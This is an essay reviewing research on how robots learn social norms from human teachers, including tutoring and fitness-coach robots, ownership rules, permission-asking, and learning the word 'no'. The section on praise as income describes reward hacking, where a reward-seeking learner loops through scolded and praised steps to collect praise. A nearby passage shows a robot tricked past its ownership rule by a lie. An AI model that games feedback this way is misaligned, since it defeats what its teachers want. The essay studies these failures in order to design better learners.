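Nearly all these counts come from English-speaking homes in the United States and Britain. Researchers who study language socialisation, or how children learn a community's ways through everyday talk, usually record family life in detail and analyse particular episodes instead of calculating rates. In one large project of this kind, a team filmed 32 middle-class families in Los Angeles for about 50 hours each. The parents used "time outs" and "pep talks" to get children to control their feelings and treat others better. They also combined words of approval and disapproval with looks, gestures and facial expressions, many of which would be missing from a transcript.

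Research on family storytelling in Taiwan suggests a bigger problem with hourly counts, which is that they can miss lessons taught through stories. Taiwanese parents tell stories about a young child's misdeeds in a way that brings out the child's shame, whereas European-American middle-class parents tend to tell stories that support the child's self-esteem. If a family tells the story of a broken vase several times, the child gets several lessons from one offence, but an observer who logged only interventions would count just the original scolding. The research doesn't give an hourly rate, so it can't show whether Taiwanese children receive more normative teaching overall or just a different form of it.

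### What recordings would settle the question

Researchers would need sound and video of whole days, inside and outside the home, from communities that bring up children differently. They would have to code every objection, regardless of speaker or target, along with the act it concerned, the reason and any general rule the speaker stated. They would have to code stories about past misdeeds separately. They would also have to ask caregivers about unclear cases, as Dahl did, and test the same children later to see whether those who had heard clearer distinctions made them earlier.

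Estimating a single child's rate of these events would take much more recording than researchers have usually made. Dahl, for example, filmed each child for at most seven and a half hours. About 100 events are enough to estimate a child's rate to within 20% either way. At 0.67 an hour, recording 100 cases of harm to others would take 150 hours. Breaches of convention occurred about once every four and a half hours in Dahl's study, so recording 100 would take around 450 hours.

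Recording on that scale is feasible. Shanahan on Literacy's *Is There Really a 30 Million-Word Gap?* describes a 2017 study in which Gilkerson and colleagues used automatic recorders to collect 49,765 hours of audio from 329 families, an average of 151 hours each. But they measured how many words children heard, and a word count doesn't record what a parent was objecting to.

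## What robots have learned from one teacher over many sessions

A one-year-old gets about 15,000 corrections a year from his mother, on the lowest estimate from Dahl's recordings. The robots that come closest to this kind of upbringing spent between a few minutes and a few months with a teacher. None of the robots in the main experiments, which appeared between 2018 and 2023, used a language model, so any information they had about people had to come from the teacher or their designers.

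### A tutor trained in three hours

Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, taught a small humanoid robot to help children aged eight to ten with a touchscreen game about food webs. The child moved ten animals around the screen to feed them and keep them alive. The robot received 210 numbers describing the situation, such as each animal's energy and the time since the child last touched something. It had 655 possible actions of seven types. It could draw attention to an item, move an animal close to, onto or away from something, congratulate the child, encourage her, or remind her of the rules.

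The teacher was a psychology PhD student who did not know the hypotheses or how the learning program worked. She sat out of the child's view with a tablet. At the start she chose every action, but the robot soon began suggesting actions, which she could accept, cancel or replace. If she did nothing, the robot carried out its suggestion after a short delay. She taught the robot during sessions with 25 children, for a little over three hours in total. The robot then worked on its own with 25 other children, and a further 25 played with a passive robot that gave instructions at the start but no help during the game.

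The children took a test before and after playing. On average they gained 12% of the knowledge they had been missing with the passive robot, 11% when the teacher supervised the robot and 14% when it ran alone. The statistics favoured the conclusion that the robot's behaviour made no difference to learning, but its behaviour did affect how the children played. Those with an active robot discovered more of the correct pairings of animal and food, whether or not the teacher was supervising it. They also kept their animals alive longer when the teacher supervised the robot, with weaker evidence of the same effect when it ran alone. On its own, the robot therefore reproduced its teacher's influence on the children's play fairly well.

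The robot matched its teacher more closely in when it acted than in how often. It congratulated children about as soon after an animal had eaten as she did, and its timing was also similar for the other four types of action that were common enough to compare. But it used four of those five types at different rates from hers. Senft and colleagues suspect this is because the learning method can reuse some remembered examples far more often than others. The robot never moved one animal directly onto another, because the teacher had never shown it that. Senft and colleagues also admit that a random or hand-written policy might have done as well, since they compared the robot only with its teacher and with a robot that did nothing.

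The number of suggestions the teacher accepted, the number she refused and the number of actions she started herself all stayed roughly constant over the 25 children, although the researchers had expected her work to decrease as the robot improved. In a published log of one minute with the 23rd child, the robot made eight suggestions. She accepted two, replaced two with something else and chose to wait in the other four cases. She nevertheless wrote in her diary that the job became much easier, but also that she tended to stop the robot's suggestions "even when they are valid". The robot made suggestions too often for her to judge each one properly.

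She also adapted her teaching to the robot. *LEADOR*, in which the researchers look back on the study, reports that she noticed the robot rarely started certain actions, so she used them more towards the end to help it learn them. Assistance games predict this kind of deliberate teaching, but the robot was not designed to recognise it. It stored each of her choices as the right thing to do in that situation, even if she had made the choice partly to teach the robot.

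### A coach for ten runners

The tutoring robot met each child once. Winkle and colleagues used the same approach with people who came back repeatedly, to see whether a robot could learn to treat each person differently. The robot led runners through a nine-week National Health Service programme, with three sessions a week, that trains beginners to run five kilometres.

Before teaching the robot, the fitness instructor spent 12.5 hours with the researchers deciding what it could do and what information it should receive. Its actions included praise, jokes, sympathy, and advice to speed up or slow down. Its 20 inputs included the runner's progress through the current run, heart rate, speed and scores on a personality questionnaire. The programme's timetable set when to run and when to walk, so the robot did not have to learn that.

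The instructor also helped write a set of fixed rules for a second version of the coach. He left out jokes and advice to speed up because he could not name conditions in which they would always be suitable. A badly timed joke could spoil a session, and telling an exhausted runner to speed up could be unsafe. With the tablet, he could use both because he could see the runner. This is good evidence for teaching through interaction, since the instructor could show the robot when to use them even though he couldn't write a rule for it.

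Nine of the ten runners went on to the 28 sessions that the robot led alone. Winkle (2021), in *Expert-informed design and automation of persuasive, socially assistive robots*, gives the number of these sessions as 32. The runners did not know that the instructor had stopped controlling the robot. It used a similar mix of actions to the one it had used under his supervision. It also behaved differently with two runners whom he had identified as needing different kinds of support, whereas the fixed rules produced almost identical behaviour for both. The comparison somewhat favours the taught robot, because the fixed rules allowed fewer actions. The other evidence is mostly comments from runners, one of whom said that the robot now told them to slow down when they were really tired.

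### How the coach chose an action

The coach remembered each situation in which the instructor had used or judged an action, together with the score from his response (1 for approval, 0 for no response, −1 for refusal). To act in a new situation, it looked up the most similar remembered situation for each action. This is a form of nearest-neighbour learning. With n inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, the similarity between a new situation x′ and a remembered one x is

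Δ = 1 − [(x′₁ − x₁)² + … + (x′ₙ − xₙ)²] / n

The robot multiplied the similarity by the past score r:

expected reward = Δ × r

It then chose the action with the highest result. In an invented example with only two inputs, progress through the run and heart rate, the runner is at (0.8, 0.8).

| Action | Closest remembered situation | Past score | Similarity | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
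| Praise | (0.9, 0.8) | 1 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| "Speed up" | (0.3, 0.5) | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Mention the time left | (0.7, 0.8) | 0 | 0.995 | 0 |
| Joke | (0.8, 0.9) | −1 | 0.995 | −0.995 |

For praise, the differences are 0.1 and 0, so the similarity is 1 − 0.01/2 = 0.995. The robot praises the runner. It does not joke, because the instructor once refused a joke in almost the same situation. The real coach did this calculation twice, once to choose the type of action and once to choose a style, such as sympathetic or challenging, then combined the results.

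The rule explains why the robot could learn how to treat each runner. Eight of the 18 inputs it used were fixed for each runner, including the personality scores and the usual level of activity. Two situations involving the same runner match exactly on all eight, so the closest example would often be something the instructor had done with that person. For a new runner, the robot would have had to use examples from whichever runner had the most similar scores, which the study did not test.

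### Why it did not learn when to be quiet

The same rule explains the coach's main failure. The software described the situation to the learning program twice a second, and the program suggested an action every time. It had no examples of the instructor doing nothing, because his silence was not recorded as one.

In the two-input case, suppose the runner is at (0.6, 0.65), where the instructor has always kept quiet. Praise and "speed up" both have a similarity of 0.944 and a past score of 1, so the robot will choose one of them. If it had stored "do nothing" at that point with a score of 1, that option would have an expected reward of 1, and the robot would choose it. At (0.8, 0.8), the same memory would give "do nothing" an expected reward of only 0.969, so the robot would still choose praise, at 0.995. A single example of silence would therefore be enough to keep the robot quiet at the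 first point without stopping it from giving praise at the second.

Winkle and colleagues had set a threshold below which the robot should make no suggestion, but it did not reduce the number of suggestions. They had also included the time since the last action, as a fraction of a minute, but it had little effect because it was one of 18 inputs. If the instructor had praised a runner 30 seconds after the previous action, and the robot had only just spoken, the difference of 0.5 would lower the similarity between the two situations by 0.25/18, or about 0.014. The tutoring robot's teacher could mark on her tablet which inputs mattered for each action, and the program ignored the others. Under the same formula, with two marked inputs, a difference of 0.5 in one of them would lower the similarity by 0.125. Marking inputs probably helps to explain why the tutoring robot learned its teacher's timing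 better.

For the final sessions, the researchers limited the coach to one suggestion every 30 seconds, the same rate as the fixed rules. The coach therefore learned its choice of words from the instructor, while the designers set the pauses. *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy* (2025) notes that an earlier exercise robot taught interactively had struggled with timing, and that learning from experts can take a lot of resources.

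The failure matters because many norms require people to hold back, and a program that records only actions cannot store an example of restraint. Neither program could separate the teacher's personal style from what any tutor or coach ought to do, since both stored only situations, actions and scores.

### Rules about other people's property

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, instead gave their robot explicit rules. Each rule forbids an action under certain conditions, such as throwing an object away if anybody owns it. The robot may take any action that no rule forbids.

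A person can teach the robot by stating a rule or by allowing and forbidding actions on particular objects. When a person forbids something, the robot's program starts with the broadest possible rule, such as "throw nothing away", and adds conditions until the rule covers as few allowed objects as possible. Nichols's size principle instead favours the narrowest rule that fits. When a person states a rule, the program may narrow it but never widens it, because somebody who tells a robot not to touch her stuff may mean only while she is using it, but hardly ever means everybody's stuff. This is sensible, but it would also stop a household robot from extending its owner's rule about her own letters to her lodger's letters.

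Being told not to do something can also teach the robot who owns what. The program uses Bayes' rule:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the household robot thinks there is a 30% chance that an old envelope belongs to the lodger, and its only relevant rule is never to throw away his things. It tries to throw the envelope away and somebody stops it. The robot had expected a ban with probability 0.3 overall, and with probability 1 if the envelope was his, so it now puts the probability that the envelope is his at 1 × 0.3/0.3 = 1. But the person might have stopped it because the envelope had a useful phone number on the back. A single "no" could mean either that the robot is wrong about who owns the envelope or that it is missing a rule. Tan and colleagues used a fixed threshold to choose between these explanations. If the current rules conflict with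 more than 10% of what people have told the robot, it looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about who owns things.

They tested the program in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks. Each of three people owned five, and nobody owned the rest. The program had to learn not to throw away anything with an owner, pick up anything belonging to one particular person, or collect anything red. The table shows how often the learned rules gave the right answer.

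| What the program knew about ownership | Told about all blocks | Told about half | Told about a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owned what, for certain | 99.5% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| Who owned what, with 40–80% confidence | 88.9% | 84.2% | 76.1% |
| Nothing learned; everything allowed | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% |

When there were few examples or ownership was uncertain, the program often learned rules quite different from the real ones, but the learned rules still gave the right answer about three-quarters of the time or more. A teacher watching the robot in that room might not notice the difference, but it would show when someone rearranged the blocks or brought in new ones.

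In another test the program had to clear all 20 blocks while learning from its mistakes. It made about 6.3 mistakes whether it was collecting the blocks or throwing them away. A program that assumed everything was allowed would have made 8.75 mistakes when collecting and 15 when throwing away, so learning helped much more with throwing away. The corrections in these tests came from software that always gave the right answer and named the true owner when ownership mattered, a consistency few human teachers have.

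The researchers showed the physical robot, a Baxter, only in a video. One of them stops it from throwing away a red object by saying, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot takes this as a ban on that act, a claim to the object and a general rule. It leaves the other red objects alone because it correctly predicts that they belong to the same person. When a second person tells it to throw away one of the first person's objects, it refuses and apologises. The second person then claims to be the only owner, and the robot throws the object away. The robot could therefore keep a norm when a stranger ordered it to break it, but the stranger could get around the norm by lying about who owned the object. The robot could also learn only what it must not do itself, and could not represent a rule that applied to everybody.

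### Asking what is allowed

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, had a Pepper robot learn norms by asking about them. An experimenter drove it to ten places on a university campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each place, the robot guessed what kind of room it was in, and the experimenter told it the answer. It then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about whether it was allowed to do something there, choosing at random from six actions: talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching and walking around. The experimenter was Pepper's only teacher, but he based his typed replies on earlier studies of what people consider acceptable, so he was passing on the views of a larger group.

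Five of the rooms were of a kind Pepper had already seen, and it recognised four of them. It correctly treated four of the other five as new. It learned that it could talk loudly in kitchens but not in the other four kinds of room. It recorded each answer as a range, with [1, 1] for a single "yes" and [0, 0] for a single "no". The experimenter told it that talking quietly was not allowed in the first library but was allowed in the second, so it widened the range from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5].

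Pepper asked three questions in each of ten rooms, which makes 30 answers. Its final table has entries for 24 combinations of action and kind of room, so it must have asked about six of them twice. Six entries are uncertain, which implies that every repeated question got a different answer the second time. Two rooms of the same kind may have had different norms, as a silent reading room and a group study area do, or the experimenter may have been inconsistent. Pepper couldn't distinguish between these explanations because it recorded only the kind of room. If it had visited each kind only once, every entry would have been completely certain.

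Pepper also did not have to use the norms it had learned to choose its actions; Ayub and Wagner left that for later work. If it had relied on its own guesses about which room it was in, it would sometimes have applied the norms of the wrong room.

### How much teachers differ

Each of these studies had a single teacher, or a program in place of one, so they cannot show how much the result depends on who teaches. Ayub and colleagues provide some evidence from 40 volunteers, but the volunteers taught their robots the names of objects, not norms.

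None of the 25 objects got the same name from every volunteer. The number of different names ranged from three, for the apple and the banana, to 14, for a red cup. Ninety percent of the volunteers chose the most common name for the apple, but only 25% chose the most common name for the red cup. Ten people gave the same name to at least two different objects, and seven gave at least one object more than one name. In terms of the earlier calculation about music, teachers differed little on the apple and a lot on the red cup, and a robot with one teacher could not have known which kind of object it was learning about.

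People may agree more about norms than about names, since they object if a neighbour opens their post but not if he calls a mug a cup. Still, the study shows that people left to teach in their own way will not produce the consistent lessons that Tan's simulation assumed.

Half the volunteers had a robot with the forgetful program described earlier. It found 52% of the objects the volunteers tested it on in the first session, but only 29% in the second and 26% in the fifth. The other half had a robot that stored a summary of each kind of object, and its accuracy stayed between 53% and 55% throughout.

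Teachers did little to repair the forgetting, and only six of the 40 retaught the robot an object from an earlier session. People who had programmed robots before tried harder when theirs was forgetful. By the last session they were showing it each object about 11 times, compared with three times for the others, but their robots were no more accurate. The owner of a forgetful home robot would need to notice which lessons it had lost, and effort alone would not be enough if each new lesson erased an old one.

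### What the designers had already supplied

In every case the teacher filled in part of a structure that the designers had built.

| Robot | Built in beforehand | Left to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor | 655 actions, 210 inputs, the wording of its remarks | Which action to use in which situation |
| Gym coach | Actions and phrases, 20 inputs including personality scores, the running timetable, later a 30-second pause | What to do for each runner |
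| Baxter | The idea of ownership, a list of possible conditions such as colour and place, the form of a rule, trust in what people claim | Which acts to forbid and who owns what |
| Pepper | Six actions, the idea of permission, questions to ask, image software trained on pictures of places | Names for rooms and what is allowed in them |
| Fetch | Software for detecting objects and pointing at them | Names for objects |

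Unusually, the fitness instructor helped design the structure as well as fill it in. The table supports the critics who argue that a learner must start with a lot built in, although much of what was built into these robots was specific to one task and not a general disposition to learn from people. None of the robots needed a wish to please or fit in, because their software automatically followed the stored lessons, so the experiments don't test Byrnes's claim about motivation.

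### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later work has improved several of these parts separately. Baxter's rules were less accurate when it was unsure who owned what, and newer systems infer ownership much better. *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to infer ownership from each person's role in the household and who has used an object. The system asks a question only when several owners are plausible. In a simulated home, it identified exactly the right owner or owners for 98.8% of objects. The robot in *COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) has no teacher and infers ownership by watching people use things over a long period. It uses this information to find somebody's backpack. But neither system learns what one may do with another person's belongings.

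Other robots and agents have become better at following one user's changing wishes. The robot in *CarryOn* (2026) remembers a person's preferences between conversations, and it followed revised sandwich preferences in 20 of 24 steps. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a robot arm that updates its reward after each of five spoken or written corrections, all within an hour. The agent in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps an explicit record of what its user likes and revises it when her tastes change. These systems solve the problem of the records in the owner's flat, but not the problem of the letters.

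Researchers have also looked for ways to require less time and patience from a human teacher. *COOPERA* (2025) studies robot assistance over several days, using simulated people instead of real ones. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026) pools corrections from 20 people so that a robot can use them in new tasks.

The closest follow-up on norms also uses several teachers instead of one. In *Mind the Context*, Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues (2026) trained a program to judge how appropriate nine actions, such as vacuuming or starting a conversation, would be for a robot in computer-generated pictures of a home and five office spaces. The program learned to predict the average rating from about three people per picture, on a scale from 1 to 5. It learned one place at a time while retraining on a small stored set of earlier pictures. Learning new places raised its error on the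 old ones by 0.02 points, compared with 0.08 without this retraining.

Its typical error was 0.78 points, and its answers had a correlation of 0.55 with people's ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. Three small vision-language models with no special training had only slightly larger errors, from 0.84 to 0.86, but their correlations were between −0.16 and 0.22. Evidently, a model's answers can be close to the average rating but do little to distinguish the actions people find better from those they find worse. The models had at most three billion parameters, so the comparison reveals little about what the best models of late 2026 can do.

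Researchers who test whether machines can learn unfamiliar norms have largely switched from robots to software agents. *NormGym* (2026), for example, places agents in communities with 50 arbitrary norms, which the agents have to discover from how others behave and react.

*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study in which people who look after older adults will each teach a pair of robot arms over three visits to a realistic home, without a robotics expert to advise them. On the last visit, each person will choose what to teach. The study covers household skills, not norms, and had no results yet in August 2026.

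## Whether learners read the teacher's signals correctly

The robot gym coach never had to interpret its instructor's voice, because he taught it by tapping a tablet. A household robot's owner would probably talk to it and sometimes grab its arm, and the robot would have to work out what she meant. Förster and colleagues tested a small part of this ability in two experiments in which the iCub robot had to learn when to say "no".

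### Where children might get "no"

"No" is among the first ten words that children say, although it doesn't name anything a parent can point to. The psychoanalyst René Spitz suggested that children learn it from being forbidden things. In his account, a parent says "no" and stops the child from reaching for something, and the child is frustrated and connects the word with that feeling. Later she says "no" herself when somebody offers her something she doesn't want.

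A child might also learn the word "no" from parents who describe her feelings. If she turns her head away from a spoonful of fish, her father may say, "No, you don't like fish," so she hears the word after the bad feeling has begun.

Both accounts require a learner with feelings, so Förster and colleagues gave the iCub a simple substitute, a mood that could be positive, neutral or negative. It smiled and reached for boxes it "liked", and frowned and turned away from boxes it "disliked". The researchers changed its likes and dislikes between sessions.

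In the rejection experiment, ten adults taught the robot about the shapes on five boxes and often commented on its likes and dislikes. In the prohibition experiment, ten other adults did the same, but in the first three sessions they also had to keep the robot away from two or three of the boxes. Pushing the robot's arm back made it frown. The last two sessions had no forbidden boxes, so the researchers could compare the two groups under the same conditions.

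### How the robot chose its words

The robot learned in three steps:

1. After each session, software split the teacher's speech into utterances and kept one word from each, the one that stood out most in pitch, loudness and length.
2. It stored that word with a record of the robot's state while the teacher was speaking, including what the robot was doing, which box it was looking at and its mood.
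3. In later sessions, the robot compared its current state with the stored ones about 30 times a second, and said a word once that word had matched best for long enough.

The robot could not hear during a session, so it could answer a question correctly only by luck. It started from scratch with each teacher, so each experiment produced ten learners with one teacher each.

Among the teachers who had to forbid things, about one in seven or eight utterances contained a negative word. Prohibitions were the most common kind of negative utterance. In 61% of them, a negative word stood out enough for the software to keep it, compared with 38% of comments on the robot's dislikes.

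### Two-thirds right or one-third right

A rater watched each exchange and judged whether the robot's negative words, mostly "no", fitted the situation. In the last two sessions they fitted about 30% of the time in the prohibition experiment, compared with 65–70% in the rejection experiment. Subtracting those sessions from the totals gives the figures for sessions 2 and 3. (In session 1 the robot had no words yet.)

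| Negative words that fitted | Rejection experiment | Prohibition experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions 2 and 3 | 91 of 140 (65%) | 100 of 146 (68%) |
| Sessions 4 and 5 | 57 of 84 (68%) | 41 of 136 (30%) |

The robots in the prohibition experiment therefore did as well as the others at first, then got much worse. The change of task explains some of this. When a robot said "no" while reaching for a forbidden box, it seemed to be reminding itself of the rule, and the rater accepted 25 of 29 such cases in sessions 2 and 3. Once no box was forbidden, the same behaviour made less sense. But the share of the robots' other negative words that were fitting also fell, from 64% to 29%.

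These numbers are rough. A second rater judged a fifth of the material, and the two raters agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Neither was consistently more generous, so the disagreement probably made the comparison less precise without favouring one group. Each group also had only ten learners, and some hardly used the word. In the last two sessions of the prohibition experiment, one robot produced 37 negative words and another produced none. When the researchers averaged over robots instead of words, the gap was still large, at 74% against 33%.

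### What went wrong

Förster and colleagues traced the problem to timing. Teachers were instructed to restrain the robot's arm when forbidding something, but in 46% of cases they didn't, and often just held the box out of reach. They spoke before pushing the arm in 12% of cases and while pushing it in only 18%. In the rest, their words partly overlapped with a push or came shortly after one.

The robot reached only for boxes it liked, so its mood was positive until somebody pushed its arm. If a teacher said "No, you can't touch that" while lifting a box away, the software stored "no" with smiling and reaching. In a later session, the robot might smile at a box it liked, reach for it and say "no". If the teacher began to push the robot's arm halfway through her sentence, the software stored "no" twice, once with the mood before the push and once with the mood after it.

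A prohibition usually comes before the frustration it causes, so a learner that connects only things that happen at the same time will tend to miss the link between them. Comments on the robot's dislikes didn't have this problem, because the teachers were responding to the robot's frown. The robot was in a negative mood during about two-thirds of these comments and in a positive mood during fewer than a tenth.

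The results for individual robots fit this explanation less well. Three teachers' prohibitions coincided with a negative mood at least about twice as often as with a positive one. Their robots should have done best, but in the last two sessions only 12 of their 58 negative words fitted, compared with 29 of 78 for the other robots. The numbers are small, and the robots also picked up "no" from other kinds of remark, but good timing was evidently not enough. The robots' deafness must also have contributed, since 28 of the 136 negative words in those sessions seemed to contradict a factual statement by the teacher, and the rater judged all 28 wrong.

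Spitz could still be right, because a child can be frustrated without being touched. In Dahl's recordings, fewer than a fifth of mothers' interventions were physical, so the iCub's teachers may have behaved normally. Förster and colleagues also found home videos in which a parent's words alone upset a child. They suggest that the child may have learned from earlier restraint that resisting is useless, may infer the parent's displeasure from their tone, or may find a sharp tone upsetting in itself. Simple association could be enough only in the last case. In the other two, the child would need goals and some idea of what the parent will do next. Choosing between these accounts would require precise timings of parents' prohibitions and children's distress, which the researchers could not find in earlier work.

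### When praise becomes an income

Förster and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning as a more powerful alternative to association. But a reinforcement learner can misread its teacher in another way, by treating praise as a goal in itself.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a dog called Fido. His owner wants him to follow a path to the house and stay out of the garden. The path goes up the left side of a three-by-three grid and along the top to the house in the top right corner. Suppose praise is worth 0.5 to Fido, a scolding −0.5 and a treat 1, and his owner praises every correct step and scolds every wrong one.

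| Fido's move | Response | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Up the path | Praise | 0.5 |
| Up the path | Praise | 1.0 |
| Right, towards the house | Praise | 1.5 |
| Down, into the garden | Scolding | 1.0 |
| Down, through the garden | Scolding | 0.5 |
| Left, out of the garden and back to the start | Praise | 1.0 |

If Fido goes straight home and gets a treat at the door, he earns 2.5 and the lesson ends. Each lap through the garden before he goes home would add 1 to his total. If he cares only about rewards and is in no hurry, he will never go home. A household robot could find a similar loop if its owner scolded it mildly for picking up a letter and praised it warmly for putting the letter back.

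A learner that treats feedback as information about what the teacher wants doesn't have this problem. It starts with several possible target behaviours and updates their probabilities:

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

Here π* is the behaviour the teacher wants, h is everything that has happened so far, and f is her response to action a in situation s. Suppose the robot thinks its teacher is equally likely to want the letters left alone or collected, and expects her to praise right actions and scold wrong ones 90% of the time. She scolds it for picking up a letter and praises it for putting the letter back. The probability of both responses is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if she wants the letters left alone, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if she wants them collected. The odds are now 81 to 1 for leaving them alone, and the robot has nothing to gain by picking up another letter.

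### How people actually give feedback

Ho and colleagues asked 39 people to respond to single moves by 24 virtual dogs, on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. On average, their responses to the six moves in the loop added up to +1.20. A stricter test also took account of what each person thought a dog would prefer. By that test, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a reward-seeking dog could exploit. For example, the lap through the garden gives a dog two scoldings and four praises, and 35 of them thought a dog would prefer that to nothing.

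The kind of reward made no clear difference. In a second experiment, 36 of 40 people created loops when they could give only shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, as did 35 of 40 who could give only praise and scoldings. In later experiments, people taught real learning algorithms and again tended to use feedback as communication.

Teachers became less generous as a dog improved. When a single dog seemed to learn over several days and then walked the loop, their responses to it averaged +0.67. The earlier conference version, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), reports that 24 of the 37 teachers still gave the loop a positive total. After seven days of perfect behaviour, the average was close to zero, but teachers were still praising the correct steps. A learner that assumed praise always meant the same thing might conclude from the decline that those steps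 had become less correct.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) criticises earlier learning methods for assuming that a teacher's feedback does not depend on how the learner is currently behaving. Some of these methods made this assumption even though they already treated feedback as comments on behaviour. A teacher's "good" may mean that an action was right, or only that it was better than the last attempt.

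Teachers also differ in what they comment on. Of the 39 teachers, 15 mostly rewarded correct moves, as Ho and colleagues had predicted. Another 16 praised a dog for being on the path even if it was walking away from the house, although most of them had mentioned the house when describing the task. A robot designed for the first kind of teacher but taught by the second would learn that walking away from the house was right.

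Punishment can also work as a message. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something. This fits Hadfield's broad idea of sanctions, which includes mockery. A robot that measured sanctions only by how much they hurt would underestimate many of them.

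### Instruction and feedback together

Teachers can avoid some of these misunderstandings by also saying what to do. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites work by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, who found that a learning agent performed better when people could give it both rewards and advice about actions.

*Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), by Rosen and others, applies this idea to norms. People teaching a simulated robot gave both kinds of feedback, choosing between them depending on how expert the robot seemed and how well it was learning. The researchers therefore built a program that learns from both. It represents the norms as a reward function and searches for the rewards under which the teacher's desired behaviour is most likely. It learned faster and performed better when teachers could say which rooms were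 acceptable instead of correcting every move within a room.

Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, a companion paper from the same year, give the details. At each point the program assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in situation s. If the teacher says which action is right, the program adjusts its rewards to make that action more likely. If she gives a score f to the action it has just taken, the program tries to reduce

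loss = −f × log π(a | s)

so a positive score makes the action more likely and a negative score makes it less likely.

Suppose the robot is in a corridor and has a 50% chance of going forward, 30% of going left and 20% of going right. If the teacher says "go left", the robot learns which of the three actions to prefer. If the teacher instead gives going forward a score of −1, the robot becomes less likely to go forward but doesn't learn whether left or right is better.

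Hsiung and colleagues tested the program on a grid of 50 coloured squares, where it had to reach a goal and avoid forbidden colours. More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more evaluation tended to help the robot reach the goal. A mixture of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation gave the best compromise.

All the teachers were programs, however, and the results depended heavily on how they evaluated the robot. The robot learned well from teachers that scored only its latest action and assumed it would behave perfectly afterwards. Other teachers scored the long-term prospects of its current behaviour, but the robot treated those scores as ratings of its latest action. When it gave future rewards a lot of weight, it then reached the goal but broke many norms, and when it gave future rewards little weight, it broke few norms but hardly ever reached the goal. Real teachers take a learner's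 progress into account, so they may be harder to learn from than the teachers that worked best here.

### What teachers think the robot is learning

Teachers can misread learners too, and a teacher who misjudges what the robot has learned will give it the wrong next lesson. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of two learning robots, one cleaning a room and the other pushing a box of medicine across a table, and asked after each video how they would help the robot learn. The 204 answers included approval and disapproval, corrections, demonstrations and information about the room or the task. Some people said they would deliberately hold back, to let the robot become independent or to see whether it had learned. A program like the gym coach's would miss this because it doesn't record silence as a lesson.

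Hilpert and colleagues argue that much of what engineers treat as noise in human teaching is systematic. If they are right, a learner could model it instead of averaging it out. They studied people who couldn't intervene, because teachers who can intervene often adjust their signals to make up for a robot's faults. One adult in the iCub rejection experiment did this, speaking unnaturally because he had a theory about the algorithm and wanted to "win the teaching game". In Hilpert and colleagues' study, though, people's descriptions of how they would teach may not match what they would do with a robot in front of them.

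*Grounding Insight* (2026) analysed the same 204 answers together with 816 statements about what the robots were learning. Observers tended to equate learning with visible success. When a robot was exploring (trying actions to discover what they do), many thought it was behaving randomly or not learning at all. An owner who thought so might correct the robot for trying actions it needed to try.

Teachers can also see learning where there is none. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of them the robot wasn't learning, but people adapted their demonstrations in response to its gaze and scripted reactions, so their extra effort was wasted. In Ho and colleagues' study, the improving dog followed a script too, yet every teacher rated it as at least somewhat responsive to feedback.

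Correcting the teacher's expectations may be easier than correcting the robot's. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) had 150 people teach a virtual robot to solve a puzzle with coloured shapes. A language model compared what each person said they were trying to teach with what the robot had learned from their examples. People who got feedback based on this comparison taught better than those who were told only how the robot had performed or were told nothing.

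The comparison produces a mismatch score:

mismatch = 1 − (intended concepts learned / all concepts learned)

This formula leaves out anything the teacher intended but the robot didn't learn. If she tries to teach different shapes and different colours, and the robot learns only about colours, the score is 1 − 1/1 = 0, a perfect match. Richter and colleagues give 0.5 for this case, which seems more sensible but doesn't follow from the formula.

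### More sessions or a better learning rule

More sessions alone would probably not have fixed the iCub's mistakes. In the first three sessions of the prohibition experiment, the researchers logged 144 negative, 147 positive and 41 neutral moods during prohibitions, though a software fault inflated one teacher's count. If the teachers had kept the same habits over ten times as many sessions, there would have been about 1,440 negative and 1,470 positive moods, and the robot would have had no better reason to connect "no" with frustration.

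If the software had stored each "no" with the robot's mood a few seconds later, it would have correctly classified the 12% of cases in which the push came after the words. It would still have failed in most of the 46% without a push, because nothing happened to change the robot's mood. Förster and colleagues propose giving the robot goals, so that it becomes frustrated whenever somebody stops it from reaching one. They expect this to improve its use of "no", but the experiments did not test it. The proposal would change the robot's motivation as well as its learning rule, which supports the view that a learner needs suitable dispositions before teaching can work.

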